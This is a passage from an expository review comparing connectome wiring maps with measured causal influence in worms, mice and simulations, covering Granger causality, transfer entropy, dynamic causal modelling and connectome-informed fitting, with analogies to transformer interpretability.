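Researchers have begun to map this missing layer. *The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans* combines anatomy, gene expression and data on which peptides bind to which receptors into a draft map of the neurons that could signal to each other through these peptides. The Transmitter reports that neurons have, on average, more of these potential links than synaptic ones. Like the synaptic map, this one shows only which signals are possible. If one neuron has a peptide and another has its receptor, someone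 still has to stimulate the first neuron to learn whether the second responds.

### Correlated activity, modules and hubs

Doubts about the worm's wiring map predate the stimulation atlas. *NeuroPAL* (Yemini, Lin and colleagues, 2021) introduced coloured markers that let researchers identify neurons in whole-brain recordings. Researchers could then check whether neurons with more synapses between them have more closely correlated activity, and found that they do not. The Transmitter describes a field split between people who could not believe the result and people who saw a natural difference between hardware and software. The Simons Foundation (2022) reported that a University of Vienna group made a similar comparison using spontaneous activity and also found that synapse counts matched the correlations poorly. According to *Synchronization properties in C. elegans* (Sar, Patton and colleagues,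 2026), the Vienna group did find that broader features of the wiring, especially highly connected hub neurons, were strongly associated with the correlations, and that inhibiting several hubs disrupted those correlations.

Randi and colleagues tested predictions of the correlations in spontaneous activity, using separate worms without the light-sensitive protein. Synapse counts predicted these correlations poorly, the simulation that follows every path did somewhat better, and the measured responses to stimulation did best.

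A map's large-scale organisation might be right even if individual pairs are wrong. Dvali, Seguin and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Diverging network architecture of the C. elegans connectome and signaling network*. They treated the wiring and the measured responses as two networks over the same 188 neurons, with 3,250 links in the wiring network and 1,151 in the response network. They then used an algorithm to sort each network's neurons into modules, which are groups of neurons with similar patterns of connection.

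The wiring had 20 modules and the responses had 6. The two groupings had an agreement score of 0.105, where 1 means identical and 0 means no more agreement than chance. The score fell to 0.014 or less when the researchers made the algorithm find the same number of modules in both networks. The wiring still had more modules when they equalized the two networks' link densities, so the difference in density does not explain the larger number.

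The exception is the pharynx, the worm's feeding organ, where wiring and responses mostly agree. Of the 17 neurons in one response module, 15 belong to the wiring's pharynx module. This is probably because only two synaptic connections link the pharynx to the rest of the nervous system. The pharynx also has less extrasynaptic signalling, according to the Simons Foundation. But stimulating pharyngeal neurons affected the rest of the head more than would be expected from those two connections.

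The two networks also had mostly different hubs, so a neuron's number of connections in the wiring map was a weak guide to its influence. Dvali and colleagues identified each network's "rich club", a set of highly connected neurons that also connect densely to each other. The response network's rich club had 16 members, of which only AVEL and AVER, a pair that helps to drive backward movement, were also in the wiring's rich club. Across all neurons, the correlation between the number of links in the two networks was 0.22.

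This last result needs some caution because the number of response links a neuron had correlated far more strongly with how often the researchers had observed it (0.71) than with its wiring. Dvali and colleagues argue that the hubs have many more links than uneven sampling can explain, and that some often-observed neurons are not hubs. Still, a more even sample might bring the two lists closer together. The networks also record only whether a link exists, so the comparison misses any agreement in strength.

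### Influence that changes while the wiring stays the same

The atlas gives one average response for each pair, and that average hides a lot of variation. Most neurons responded to some stimulations of the same partner and not to others, and the size, the time course and even the sign of the response could change. Some of this variation arises because the stimulated neuron itself does not react identically each time. To remove that part, Randi and colleagues described each response by a function $k_{ij}$, called a kernel, which converts the activity of the stimulated neuron $j$ into that of the responding neuron $i$:

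$$\Delta F_i(t) = \int_0^{\infty} k_{ij}(s)\,\Delta F_j(t - s)\,ds.$$

Here $\Delta F$ is the change in fluorescence. Kernels for the same pair were more similar to each other than to those of other pairs, but for many pairs they still varied. This variation could come from the worm's internal state, its recent history, or differences between individuals, and an atlas that pools data from 113 worms cannot distinguish these causes.

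An experiment on mice comes closer to isolating state. In *Single-Cell Perturbations Reveal Selective Modulation of Causal Connectivity During Decision-Making* (2026), Ioffe, Thiberge and colleagues trained mice to run down a virtual corridor in which towers appear on the left or right, and then turn towards the side with more towers for a reward. They used an easy version of the task, which the typical mouse got right 88% of the time. In each session they stimulated 45 excitatory neurons in the retrosplenial cortex, a brain area involved in this task, one at a time for a quarter of a second each. The data come from 20 sessions with 9 mice. In 11 of these sessions, they then stimulated the same neurons again while the mouse sat in front of a dark screen with no task.

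Each neuron had a fixed moment in the run at which the laser could hit it. On some runs the laser fired at that moment, and on comparison runs it did not. The effect on another neuron was

$$\Delta\text{Activity} = \frac{\bar r_{\text{stimulated}} - \bar r_{\text{comparison}}}{\sigma},$$

where $\bar r$ is the neuron's average fluorescence one to three seconds later and $\sigma$ is its standard deviation across runs. For a single pair this number was too noisy to use, so Ioffe and colleagues averaged it over thousands of pairs and called the average "influence". They concentrated on neurons 100 to 250 micrometres apart, since light from the stimulated cell's own branches can contaminate recordings at shorter distances. The main comparison between task and no task covered 53,662 such pairs.

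Without a task, the average influence in these pairs was close to zero. During the task it shifted by an amount that depended on the moment of stimulation and the mouse's upcoming choice. When the mouse was about to turn towards the side of the brain under the microscope, the influence was more inhibitory by 0.013 at one second into the run and more excitatory by 0.026 at 1.8 seconds, compared with no task. When the mouse was about to turn the other way, the influence was more excitatory at both moments, by 0.031 and 0.037. All of these shifts had disappeared by the time the mouse turned into an arm of the maze.

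These effects are small. The largest shift is about 8% of the change in a directly stimulated neuron's own activity, which was about 0.48 on the same scale. But strong positive and negative influences in individual pairs can average to near zero, and this method cannot measure how much any one pair changed.

The comparison between left and right turns is the strongest evidence that influence can change while the wiring stays fixed. It uses the same pairs of neurons, stimulated at the same point in the run, in a single session that mixed both turns. Early in the corridor, the influence of neurons whose normal activity was related to the task was 0.036 to 0.054 more excitatory before turns away from the recorded side than before turns towards it. For neurons chosen at random, the difference was −0.002. The connections could not have rewired back and forth from one run to the next. The stimulated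 neurons also did not become easier or harder to activate during the task, which suggests that the change occurred downstream of them.

The comparison between task and no task is weaker, because more than the task differed. Without the task, the screen was dark, the pulses came at a steady rate instead of in bursts, and the baseline was the activity just before each pulse. The analysis also includes only correct runs, so it cannot separate the effect of the mouse's decision from the effect of the towers it had seen, though either would count as a change of state.

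Ioffe and colleagues propose a mechanism and show in a simulation of six units that it could work. Suppose that stimulating a neuron lowers the activity of an inhibitory cell, which releases other neurons from inhibition. If the evidence in the corridor has already nearly silenced that inhibitory cell, stimulation can lower its activity only slightly, so the release is smaller. The same stimulus then has a more inhibitory net effect, although every weight is unchanged. This is the same effect as in the earlier example of a silent unit with a slope of zero. The experiment did not record any inhibitory cells, so the mechanism remains a hypothesis.

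### Why the maps and the responses disagree, and what carries over to a transformer

A wiring map can be a poor guide to measured influence for five reasons. Some come from biology or the difficulty of recording a living brain, and have no equivalent in an artificial network.

| Cause | Example | Counterpart in a transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Missing sign and strength | AFD excites AIY, although its genes also suggest inhibition | None, since the weights are known exactly |
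| Unmapped channels | RID affects other neurons through peptides | None in the complete model, but a partial map can omit routes |
| Many paths | Responding pairs are 2.1 steps apart on average | Yes |
| Changing state | A mouse neuron's influence depends on the upcoming choice | Yes, but the input text determines the state |
| Measurement limits | Most worm pairs pass neither test | Few, since a researcher can repeat a run and record everything |

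Nobody has worked out how much of the worm's mismatch each cause explains. Fitting the signs and strengths of the connections improved the simulation, as did removing vesicle signalling, but a large mismatch remained in both cases. Indirect paths can help to explain why some directly wired neurons did not respond and why the wiring's hubs were mostly not the hubs of influence, but they cannot explain the simulation's failure, because the simulation included them. The remaining mismatch could come from changing state, noisy data or wrong assumptions in the simulation. The poor agreement in the worm is therefore not an estimate of how badly weights will predict influence in a language model, where at least two of the causes are absent.

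A summary of a model's connections can omit their signs and the signals that travel by other routes. For example, the measure of head-to-head connection that Li and colleagues use has no sign, so it cannot show whether one head strengthens or weakens another's response. It also misses signals that travel through the MLP layers, just as a map of synapses misses signals carried by peptides. When a model generates text, a map of a single pass also misses influence between passes, because each token the model produces becomes part of its input for the next pass.

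Changing state is the cause that carries over most directly to transformers, where attention patterns and the slopes of the MLP units have the same role as the mouse's inhibitory cell. An experimenter cannot observe a worm's hunger or a mouse's attention, but a researcher can hold a model's state fixed by rerunning the same text. One head's influence on another can vary across texts, and averaging over texts can hide this variation, just as averaging over 113 worms can.

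Both teams stimulated one neuron at a time, so they could have missed influences that appear only when several neurons change together. Randi and colleagues say that future work should stimulate several neurons at once. The same limit applies fully to language models, where ablating attention heads one by one can miss a redundant group.

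## Inferring influence from recorded activity alone

Stimulating single neurons takes a specially prepared animal and a precisely aimed laser. Researchers who study people usually have only recordings, often from functional MRI (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen as an indirect sign of neural activity. The best-known methods for estimating directed influence from recordings alone are Granger causality, transfer entropy and dynamic causal modelling.

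### Three methods and their assumptions

To test for Granger causality from X to Y, a researcher fits two regressions. The first predicts Y from its own past, and the second adds the past of X:

$$y_t = a_0 + \sum_i a_i\,y_{t-i} + \varepsilon_t, \qquad y_t = a'_0 + \sum_i a'_i\,y_{t-i} + \sum_j b_j\,x_{t-j} + \eta_t.$$

The measure compares the errors the two regressions leave:

$$G_{X\to Y} = \ln\frac{\operatorname{Var}(\varepsilon)}{\operatorname{Var}(\eta)}.$$

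Granger causality from X to Y is zero if the past of X doesn't improve the prediction of Y. The method assumes that a linear regression captures the relationship between them, that this relationship stays the same throughout the recording, and that the samples are frequent enough to show causes before their effects. It also assumes that no relevant variable is missing. Granger's original definition was relative to "all the information in the universe up to time t", as *Qualitative Approximations to Causality* points out, but in practice researchers use whatever they have recorded.

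Even when these assumptions hold, $G$ measures a reduction in prediction error, which is what Barrett and Barnett (2013) mean by "effect" in *Granger causality is designed to measure effect, not mechanism*. It does not measure the size of an influence. Suppose $y_t = x_{t-1}$ plus noise, and X is random with a variance of 1. Raising X by one unit raises Y by one unit, however large the noise is. But $G = \ln 2 \approx 0.69$ if the noise has a variance of 1, and $G = \ln 1.25 \approx 0.22$ if it has a variance of 4.

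Transfer entropy, which Battaglia and colleagues used on their simulated brain areas, uses uncertainty about Y's next value instead of error variance. Like Granger causality, it first accounts for Y's own past, but it doesn't assume a linear relationship. The two measures are equivalent for signals with a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution. Tian, Chen and colleagues proved in *Quantitative relations among causality measures with applications to nonlinear pulse-output network reconstruction* (2021) that Granger causality is approximately twice the transfer entropy for sequences of brief pulses, such as neurons' spikes.

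This generality makes transfer entropy hard to estimate, because the researcher needs the probability of each combination of past values. Ten neurons that each either fire or stay silent in five successive time steps have $2^{50}$ possible histories, about a quadrillion. Researchers therefore often analyse one pair at a time and leave out the rest of the network.

Dynamic causal modelling starts from an explicit model of how the activity arises. The standard version for fMRI is

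$$\frac{dz}{dt} = \Big(A + \sum_j u_j B^{(j)}\Big)z + Cu, \qquad y = h(z) + \text{noise}.$$

Here $z$ is the unseen neural activity of each brain region, and $u$ holds the known experimental inputs, such as when a picture was on the screen. The matrix $A$ contains the coupling between regions, $B^{(j)}$ describes how input $j$ changes that coupling, and $C$ is the inputs' direct effect on the regions. The function $h$ converts neural activity into the blood signal that the scanner measures. The coupling terms form the same kind of Jacobian that Sun and colleagues use to define effective connectivity.

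The researcher writes down several models with different links and compares them by their evidence. For a model $m$ with parameters $\theta$, this is

$$p(y \mid m) = \int p(y \mid \theta, m)\,p(\theta \mid m)\,d\theta,$$

the probability of the data averaged over the parameter values that the model treated as plausible in advance. A model with needless links spreads its bets over more possibilities and so tends to score lower.

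Friston and colleagues describe Granger causality as a way to detect functional connectivity and dynamic causal modelling as a way to identify models of effective connectivity. Dynamic causal modelling can do this only as far as its model is right about the regions, the equation and the blood flow. In *Effective connectivity*, Valdes-Sosa, Roebroeck and colleagues (2011) argue that researchers need biophysical models of this kind, but must be able to check whether the data can determine the models' parameters.

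### A hidden common input

Suppose X and Y do not interact, but an unrecorded signal Z drives X after one time step and Y after two:

$$x_t = z_{t-1} + e_t, \qquad y_t = z_{t-2} + f_t.$$

Let $z$, $e$ and $f$ be independent random numbers with a variance of 1 at every step. The previous value of X, $x_{t-1}$, contains $z_{t-2}$, which also reaches Y at time $t$, so X helps to predict Y.

The past of Y is no help in predicting its next value, so the first regression leaves an error variance of 2. The second gives $x_{t-1}$ a coefficient of 0.5 and cuts the error variance to 1.5. The result is

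$$G_{X\to Y} = \ln\frac{2}{1.5} \approx 0.29, \qquad G_{Y\to X} = 0.$$

Stimulating X would not change Y, even though this looks like a one-way influence from X to Y. Transfer entropy gives the same false link because these signals are Gaussian.

A longer recording makes the analyst more certain of a link that doesn't exist. The standard error of the coefficient is about $0.87/\sqrt{T}$ for a recording of $T$ steps, so the estimate is 0.5 ± 0.09 after a hundred steps and 0.5 ± 0.0009 after a million.

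If the researcher records Z and adds it to the regression, the coefficient on X falls to zero. But if the recording of Z contains noise with a variance of 0.25, the coefficient falls only to about 0.17. Instrumental variables are another way to handle a hidden input, but they need an outside source of variation that affects Y only through X.

Statisticians call the missing condition causal sufficiency, meaning that the recordings include every common cause of the recorded variables. Biswas and Shlizerman (2022), in *Statistical Perspective on Functional and Causal Neural Connectomics*, pair it with faithfulness, which rules out influences that cancel exactly, like those along the two paths from A to B in the earlier three-unit circuit. Their method for inferring a causal graph from recordings builds on an algorithm that assumes both conditions.

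### Simulated brain scans and the dispute over dynamic causal modelling

Nobody knows the true links in a living brain, so researchers cannot check these methods against them. Smith and colleagues (2011), in *Network modelling methods for FMRI*, therefore simulated fMRI data from networks whose links they had chosen. They ran a wide range of methods on 28 simulations, which varied the network, the length and quality of the recording, and the problems in the data.

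Several methods detected links well when the data were good, including partial correlation, which measures the correlation between two regions' signals after removing what the other regions explain. Working out the direction of a link was harder. Methods that rely on time lags, such as Granger causality, performed "very poorly".

Blood flow is a likely reason. *Directed functional connectivity using dynamic graphical models* gives typical settings for this kind of simulation. In the five-region networks, neural activity within a region died away in about 50 milliseconds, while the delay of the blood response varied between regions by half a second. If X drives Y but the blood near Y responds half a second sooner, Y will appear to lead.

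Smith and colleagues found that misplaced region boundaries harmed the results most, because a badly drawn region mixes signals from several real ones. They advise great caution about results based on regions taken from an anatomical atlas.

The best of the methods for inferring direction was a statistic called Patel's τ, which Smith and colleagues describe as reasonably successful. It did much worse in a later test on one of their larger simulations, which had 50 regions. Its AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen real link ranks above a randomly chosen absent one, was 0.55, where guessing would score 0.5. A newer method that models the activity behind the scans scored 0.95 in the same test, according to *A Functional Data Method for Causal Dynamic Network Modeling of Task-Related fMRI*.

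That is encouraging for dynamic causal modelling, which also models the blood response explicitly. But in *Critical comments on dynamic causal modelling*, Lohmann, Erfurth and colleagues objected that the number of possible models explodes, that the procedure for selecting among them is questionable, and that researchers do not adequately validate the selected model. Friston, Daunizeau and Stephan (2013) replied in *Model selection and gobbledygook*, and Lohmann and colleagues (2013) answered them in *Response to commentaries on our paper*.

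The first objection is partly about computing power. Among $n$ regions there are $n(n-1)$ possible directed links, each present or absent, which gives 4,096 models for four regions and about a billion for six. Rosa, Friston and Penny (2012), in *Post-hoc selection of dynamic causal models*, examined a shortcut that fits only the model with every link, then calculates the approximate evidence for each smaller model from that one fit. Faster computers also help. *Characterizing Network Search Algorithms Developed for Dynamic Causal Modeling* reports fitting all 65,536 models in one space ten times.

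Speed does not resolve the other two objections, because evidence can rank only the models being compared. In the hidden-input example, the candidates might be no link, a link from X to Y, and a link from Y to X. If all three omit Z and treat the noise in X and Y as independent, the model with a link from X to Y will win, and by a larger margin as the data accumulate. A researcher could add a hidden region to the models, but only if they suspected it was there.

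### Errors with every neuron recorded

Recording everything doesn't help if the analyst's model has the wrong form. Leave out the time lags, and suppose that

$$x = z^2 + e, \qquad y = z^2 + f,$$

with $z$, $e$ and $f$ again independent, Gaussian and of variance 1. This time the researcher records Z perfectly and includes it in a linear regression. Positive and negative values of $z$ have the same square, so a straight line through $z$ explains nothing and its coefficient is zero. The regression uses X as a substitute for $z^2$ and gives it a coefficient of $2/3$. More data will not remove the false link.

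Das and Fiete (2020) found this kind of error in simulated circuits with strong recurrent connections. They kept a network's architecture the same and strengthened all its recurrent connections, according to *Study reveals that methods to infer the connectivity of neural circuits…* (Medical Xpress, 2020). When these connections were strong, the network produced collective patterns of activity, and neurons with no link between them became highly correlated. A wide range of inference methods then reported links between these neurons, even with "unlimited data from every cell in the circuit".

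A good method should attribute the correlation between two unconnected neurons to the neurons that drive them both. In Das and Fiete's analysis, methods fail to do this when the model they use for inference differs from the network's true dynamics. Fiete Lab's *The causal inference trap and digging out with far-out-of-equilibrium sampling* (2020) calls such a mismatch inevitable in the real world. They propose briefly suppressing the network with a simple input and recording it while it is far from equilibrium. They found that with enough of this data, even simple correlations could give much better estimates than sophisticated methods applied to ordinary activity. However, this approach is no longer passive because it requires applying an input.

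Recordings can also contain too little variation. Ogino, Sekizawa and colleagues (2026), in *Designing optimal perturbation inputs for system identification in neuroscience*, consider a linear network $x(t+1) = Ax(t) + \xi(t)$, where $\xi$ is noise. If $\hat A$ is the estimate of $A$ from a long recording of $T$ steps, the expected squared error is about

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \hat A - A\rVert_F^2 \approx \frac{1}{T}\,\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma_\xi)\,\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma_X^{-1}),$$

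where $\Sigma_\xi$ and $\Sigma_X$ are the covariance matrices of the noise and of the recorded activity. The last factor adds up one divided by the variance along each independent direction of activity. A direction with a variance of 0.01 therefore contributes a hundred times as much error as one with a variance of 1.

In their example, four variables had a lasting 10 Hz oscillation and a 40 Hz oscillation that soon died away. The passive recording captured almost none of the 40 Hz oscillation, and the estimates of the connections that produced it were badly wrong. One brief pulse revived the 40 Hz oscillation and improved the estimates. Unlike in the hidden-input example, more passive data can help here, as long as noise keeps exciting every direction a little.

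### Simulations that recovered the wiring

Under favourable conditions, passive methods can work very well. Tian and colleagues simulated 100 excitatory neurons with realistic spikes and a 25% chance of each possible connection. They computed Granger causality, transfer entropy and two simpler measures for one pair at a time. All four measures separated connected from unconnected pairs perfectly (an AUC of 1), even with recordings from only 20 of the 100 neurons.

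This result is consistent with the hidden-input example, even though the other 80 neurons were all potential hidden inputs, because the effects here were smaller. In these simulations, a spike changed another neuron's chance of firing a moment later by less than 0.01. An effect that passes through an intermediate neuron is roughly the product of two such changes, so it is below 0.0001 and easy to tell from a direct one. A shared input from a single unrecorded neuron has a weak effect for the same reason.

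Stronger shared inputs reduced accuracy. When the neurons received moderately correlated external input or fell into synchrony, Tian and colleagues guarantee an AUC of only 0.88. For a network with both excitatory and inhibitory neurons, the AUC was 0.71. Using only the unsynchronized stretches of the recording brought all of these values back above 0.99.

They also report AUC values above 0.97 for recordings from mouse brains, but this result is much weaker because nobody knew how those neurons were connected. The researchers fitted two curves to the distribution of scores, one for connected pairs and one for unconnected pairs, and treated the fitted curves as the truth. The high AUC means that the curves overlap little, which is not evidence that the links are real.

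Larger simulations have also succeeded. In *Reconstruction of recurrent synaptic connectivity of thousands of neurons from simulated spiking activity* (2015), a statistical model of spiking misclassified fewer than 1% of connections among 1,000 neurons "under ideal conditions". Wakhloo and Mizera (2026), in *Connectivity from activity in spiking neural networks*, explain why timing helps. A direct connection produces a fast peak in the correlation between two neurons, while a route through other neurons produces a slower one, because every neuron along the way smooths the signal. At high frequencies, the direct connections dominate:

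$$C_{ij} \simeq V_{ij}\,C_{jj} + C_{ii}\,V_{ji}^{*}.$$

Here $C_{ij}$ is the correlation between neurons $i$ and $j$ at one frequency, $V_{ij}$ is the direct coupling from $j$ to $i$, and the star marks a complex conjugate. Wakhloo and Mizera applied this to 5.6 hours of activity from 200 neurons in a simulated network of 1,000 and reconstructed the couplings between them. Their proof requires steady, asynchronous activity and recordings fast enough to catch the peaks, which rules out fMRI.

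Barjuan, Yamamoto and colleagues (2026), in *Regime-dependent reconstruction of structural connectivity*, studied what happens outside these favourable conditions. They simulated 512 neurons in 64 small modules and varied the average length of the axons, the fibres that connect neurons. For each length, they tried many combinations of excitatory strength and background noise. They scored every pair of neurons with a form of transfer entropy and kept the scores more than three standard deviations above the mean.

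| Average axon length | Real links found, at best | Reported links that were real, at best |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 mm | 74% | 43% |
| 0.7 mm | 62% | 47% |
| 1.5 mm | 43% | 53% |
| 3.0 mm | 26% | 48% |

The two figures in each row may not be achievable together, because they can come from different combinations of strength and noise. Even in the best case, about half of the reported links were false, though this is far better than guessing, since only 1% to 4% of possible links existed. Longer axons made real links harder to find, probably because they create more indirect routes.

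Reconstruction also depended on the state of the network. With strong excitation and little noise, the neurons fired together in bursts, and with weak excitation and a lot of noise they fired almost at random. Reconstruction worked best in between, which was also roughly where overall activity was most varied, except in the networks with the shortest axons. *A Bayesian approach for inferring neuronal connectivity from calcium fluorescent imaging data* (2011) similarly reports that synchronous bursts spoiled the estimates, even for the weak connections, after the researchers added a few neurons that strongly drove the rest.

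### From wiring to influence

Passive inference is most likely to work when the recordings include all strong common inputs, the activity is varied and mostly unsynchronised, the sampling is faster than the signals, and the model has roughly the right form. A researcher can check the sampling rate and the synchrony in the data. It is much harder to check whether a strong common input is missing, which was the problem that led to a false link being inferred with increasing confidence.

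Most of these successes recovered wiring, not influence. Tian and colleagues show that Granger causality and transfer entropy grow with the square of a connection's strength, so neither reveals whether the connection excites or inhibits. Even a perfect reconstruction of the worm's synapses would only reproduce the map that failed to predict how strongly the worm's neurons respond to stimulation.

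Wakhloo and Mizera's couplings come closer to causal influence, because they include how responsive the receiving neuron is in its current state. But they are only direct effects. The total effect of one neuron on another is the sum over all paths between them, calculated with $(I - V)^{-1}$, where $V$ is the matrix of direct effects. Many of those paths run through the 800 neurons outside the recording, and $V$ changes when the network's state does.

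A researcher can record every activation in a language model without noise or delay, which removes the problem of hidden inputs. But a transformer adds no random noise as it processes a text, so an attention head's output is an exact function of the residual stream entering its layer. Once the researcher controls for that stream as the common cause, the head's output has no variation left to compare with later activity in the model. The researcher then has to either assume the form of the relationship between the two or intervene on the head's output.

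## Combining a wiring map with perturbation data

The 2023 simulation of the worm predicted responses badly, partly because its builders had to guess the strengths and signs of the connections. In later studies, researchers used the wiring map only to decide which connections a model could have. They got the strengths from stimulation experiments, ordinary recordings, or training the model to do the job that the real circuit does.

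### Fitting the worm's connection strengths

Creamer and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging the gap between the connectome and whole-brain activity in C. elegans*, went back to the stimulation recordings behind the worm atlas. They modelled the worm's brain as a noisy linear system, which in its simplest form is

$$x_{t+1} = Wx_t + u_t + \varepsilon_t.$$

Here $x_t$ holds every neuron's activity at time $t$, $u_t$ is the stimulation and $\varepsilon_t$ is noise. The weight $W_{ij}$ can be nonzero only if the connectome contains a synapse from neuron $j$ to neuron $i$. The researchers fitted the permitted weights to the recordings.

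Signals in such a model can still pass through several neurons, so the model accounts for the measured responses between neurons with no synapse between them.

To test the model, Creamer and colleagues stimulated its neurons one at a time and compared the results with responses in worms they had not used for fitting. Responses vary from worm to worm, so even a perfect model of the average worm could not match them exactly. The model's accuracy reached 92% of the level at which the responses reproduce across worms. If the responses of two groups of worms had a correlation of 0.5, for example, a model at 92% would have a correlation of 0.46. A high score therefore means the model captures most of what is repeatable, which may be much less than what happens in one worm.

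Limiting the number of weights can improve a fit regardless of which weights remain, because there are fewer to estimate. To check for this, the researchers shuffled the connectome, moving the same number of connections to other pairs of neurons. Models that used the shuffled connectome did much worse, so the positions of the real synapses matter. Adding connections that the connectome lacks did not improve the predictions.

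The team posted the study as a preprint in November 2024, and no journal version seems to have followed.

### How far the two worm results conflict

| | 2023 simulation | Creamer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Which links exist | Connectome | Connectome |
| Strengths | Synapse counts | Fitted to recordings |
| Signs | Gene expression, with ambiguous links treated as excitatory | Fitted to recordings |
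| Compared with | The atlas of measured responses | Responses in worms left out of the fitting |
| Score | $R^2$, where 0 is as good as guessing the average | Share of the responses' own reproducibility |
| Result | Below 0 | 92% |

The main claims are compatible, because a synapse count can be a poor measure of a connection's strength even if the connectome correctly shows where the connections are.

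The two results are still in tension, though. Randi and colleagues also let the signs and strengths vary without adding connections, and their agreement with the data remained poor, so fitted strengths alone don't explain the improvement. Their fitting procedure treated the network as linear, but their simulation was nonlinear and kept its assumptions about timing. Creamer and colleagues used a linear model throughout. Creamer and colleagues' score also allows for responses that do not repeat, whereas $R^2$ counts all of that variation against the model. In the example above, a correlation of 0.46 corresponds to an $R^2$ of at most 0.21. The scoring exaggerates the gap between the two results but probably doesn't account for all of it, since noise alone would not normally push a correct model's $R^2$ below 0. Scoring both models the same way on the same worms would show how much of the gap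 is real.

The two studies also seem to disagree about signals that travel outside the synapses. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* attributes the difference between the atlas and the wiring to these extrasynaptic signals. If they were the main cause, we would expect extra connections to improve Creamer's model, but they did not. However, the 53 pairs Randi and colleagues identified as candidates for purely extrasynaptic signalling are only about 0.2% of the pairs in the atlas, so a model could get all of them wrong and still have a high average score. Matthew Creamer told The Transmitter that such signals may be very important for an individual connection, and that variation between animals could hide some of them.

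A fitted model can also give the right response for the wrong reason. Suppose A affects D only through a peptide, but the connectome contains a weak route from A through C to D. Fitting could inflate the weights on that route until stimulating A has the right effect on D. The model would then exaggerate the effect of stimulating C. Recordings in which C was stimulated would help prevent this error, but the atlas has few observations of some pairs. Hannes Buelow, a neuroscientist not involved in the study, similarly told The Transmitter that the model doesn't reveal where the causal influence comes from. Buelow suggested testing it on a part of the worm whose signalling pathways are already fairly well understood, such as the sensory system.

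In a model with one fixed $W$, each pair's response is also the same in every state. *Decomposed Linear Dynamical Systems (dLDS) models reveal instantaneous, context-dependent dynamic connectivity* argues that a single map averaged over trials can describe the general function of a group of neurons, but cannot explain changes in behaviour over seconds or minutes.

Morrison and Young (2025), in *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics*, allowed for some of this with a nonlinear model of 15 neurons that help the worm switch between crawling forwards and backwards. Each model neuron tends towards either high or low activity, and influences others through its synapses only when its own activity is high enough. They took the strengths of the gap junctions from the connectome. Many synaptic connections in this circuit combine excitatory and inhibitory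 signals, so their net effect cannot be determined by counting synapses. For the synapses, they therefore used the connectome only to set absent connections to zero, and estimated the other weights by regression from 22 whole-brain recordings.

When the recorded activity of 112 other neurons drives the model, it switches between forward and backward states much as a real worm does. However, Morrison and Young fitted its weights to recordings made without stimulation, and 25 neurons that feed into the circuit were missing from the data. The weights could therefore include the effects of hidden common inputs.

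### Measuring a link with a randomly varying laser

Pospisil and colleagues designed a method for the fruit fly that deals directly with hidden inputs. Its goal is a causal model of how strongly the fly's neurons affect each other, which they call the "effectome". They propose varying a laser at random and using it as an instrumental variable, an outside source of variation that reaches neuron Y only through neuron X.

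Let $L$ be the laser's power, with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Let $Z$ be a hidden input to both neurons, and write

$$X_t = \alpha L_t + Z_t, \qquad Y_{t+1} = \beta X_t + \gamma Z_t + \text{noise}.$$

The experimenter wants $\beta$, the direct effect of X on Y. Because the experimenter sets the laser at random, $L$ is independent of $Z$ and of the noise. The covariances with the laser are therefore

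$$\operatorname{Cov}(X_t, L_t) = \alpha, \qquad \operatorname{Cov}(Y_{t+1}, L_t) = \beta\alpha,$$

and dividing the second by the first gives

$$\beta = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(Y_{t+1}, L_t)}{\operatorname{Cov}(X_t, L_t)}.$$

The hidden input has dropped out. For comparison, take $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 0.3$ and $\gamma = 1$, and give $Z$ a variance of 1. An ordinary regression of Y on X gives

$$\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(Y_{t+1}, X_t)}{\operatorname{Var}(X_t)} = \frac{0.3 \times 2 + 1}{2} = 0.8,$$

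however long the recording is. The instrumental estimate is $0.3/1 = 0.3$. With several neurons and lasers, the same calculation uses matrices, and it needs at least as many independent lasers as stimulated neurons to separate their effects.

The method depends on the laser having no other route to Y. Pospisil and colleagues consider this plausible because light acts only on neurons that carry a light-sensitive protein. But if stray light also excites a third neuron that drives Y, the ratio will include that neuron's effect.

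The estimated effect is direct if the recording is fast enough to separate one synaptic step from the next. The simulations used one-millisecond steps. Indirect effects, which pass through other neurons, can be calculated from powers of the estimated matrix, as in the sum over paths. Slower signals, such as those carried by peptides, would need a model that includes activity from further back in time.

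### What the connectome adds, and what happens when it is wrong

An unbiased estimate can still be too noisy to use. Pospisil and colleagues simulated 121,327 neurons and stimulated one of them. If that neuron had 100 real targets, each with a weight of 0.3, and every estimated weight were typically off by 0.01, the squared weights of the real links would add up to 9 and the squared errors to about 12. Nearly all of that error would come from neurons that the stimulated neuron doesn't contact. Most of the error in their simulation also came from links whose true weight was zero.

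Only about 0.01% of neuron pairs in the fly's brain have a synapse, so the connectome can remove most of this error. Pospisil and colleagues use it as a Bayesian prior, an initial estimate that data can revise. The prior for each link is a bell curve whose mean $\mu$ is proportional to the number of synapses, with a sign set by the predicted transmitter. Its variance $\gamma^2$ (here $\gamma$ has a new meaning) is very small when the connectome shows no synapse and larger when it does.

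For one link, let $\hat x_t$ be the part of X's activity that the laser explains. The best estimate of the weight $w$ is the value that minimises

$$\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\sum_t (y_{t+1} - w\hat x_t)^2 + \frac{1}{\gamma^2}(w - \mu)^2,$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise. The first term penalises a poor fit to the data, and the second penalises distance from the connectome's value. Setting the derivative with respect to $w$ to zero gives

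$$\hat w = \frac{S}{S + k}\,b + \frac{k}{S + k}\,\mu, \qquad S = \sum_t \hat x_t^2, \qquad k = \frac{\sigma^2}{\gamma^2}.$$

Here $b$ is the instrumental estimate. The result is a weighted average of the experimental estimate and the connectome's estimate. Since $S$ grows with every time step and $k$ stays the same, the experimental estimate eventually gets more weight.

Suppose the connectome shows no link, so $\mu = 0$, but the true weight is 0.3. Let $k = 2{,}000$, and let the laser add an average of 1 to $S$ per time step.

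| Time steps | Weight given to the experiment | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 9% | 0.03 |
| 2,000 | 50% | 0.15 |
| 20,000 | 91% | 0.27 |
| 200,000 | 99% | 0.30 |

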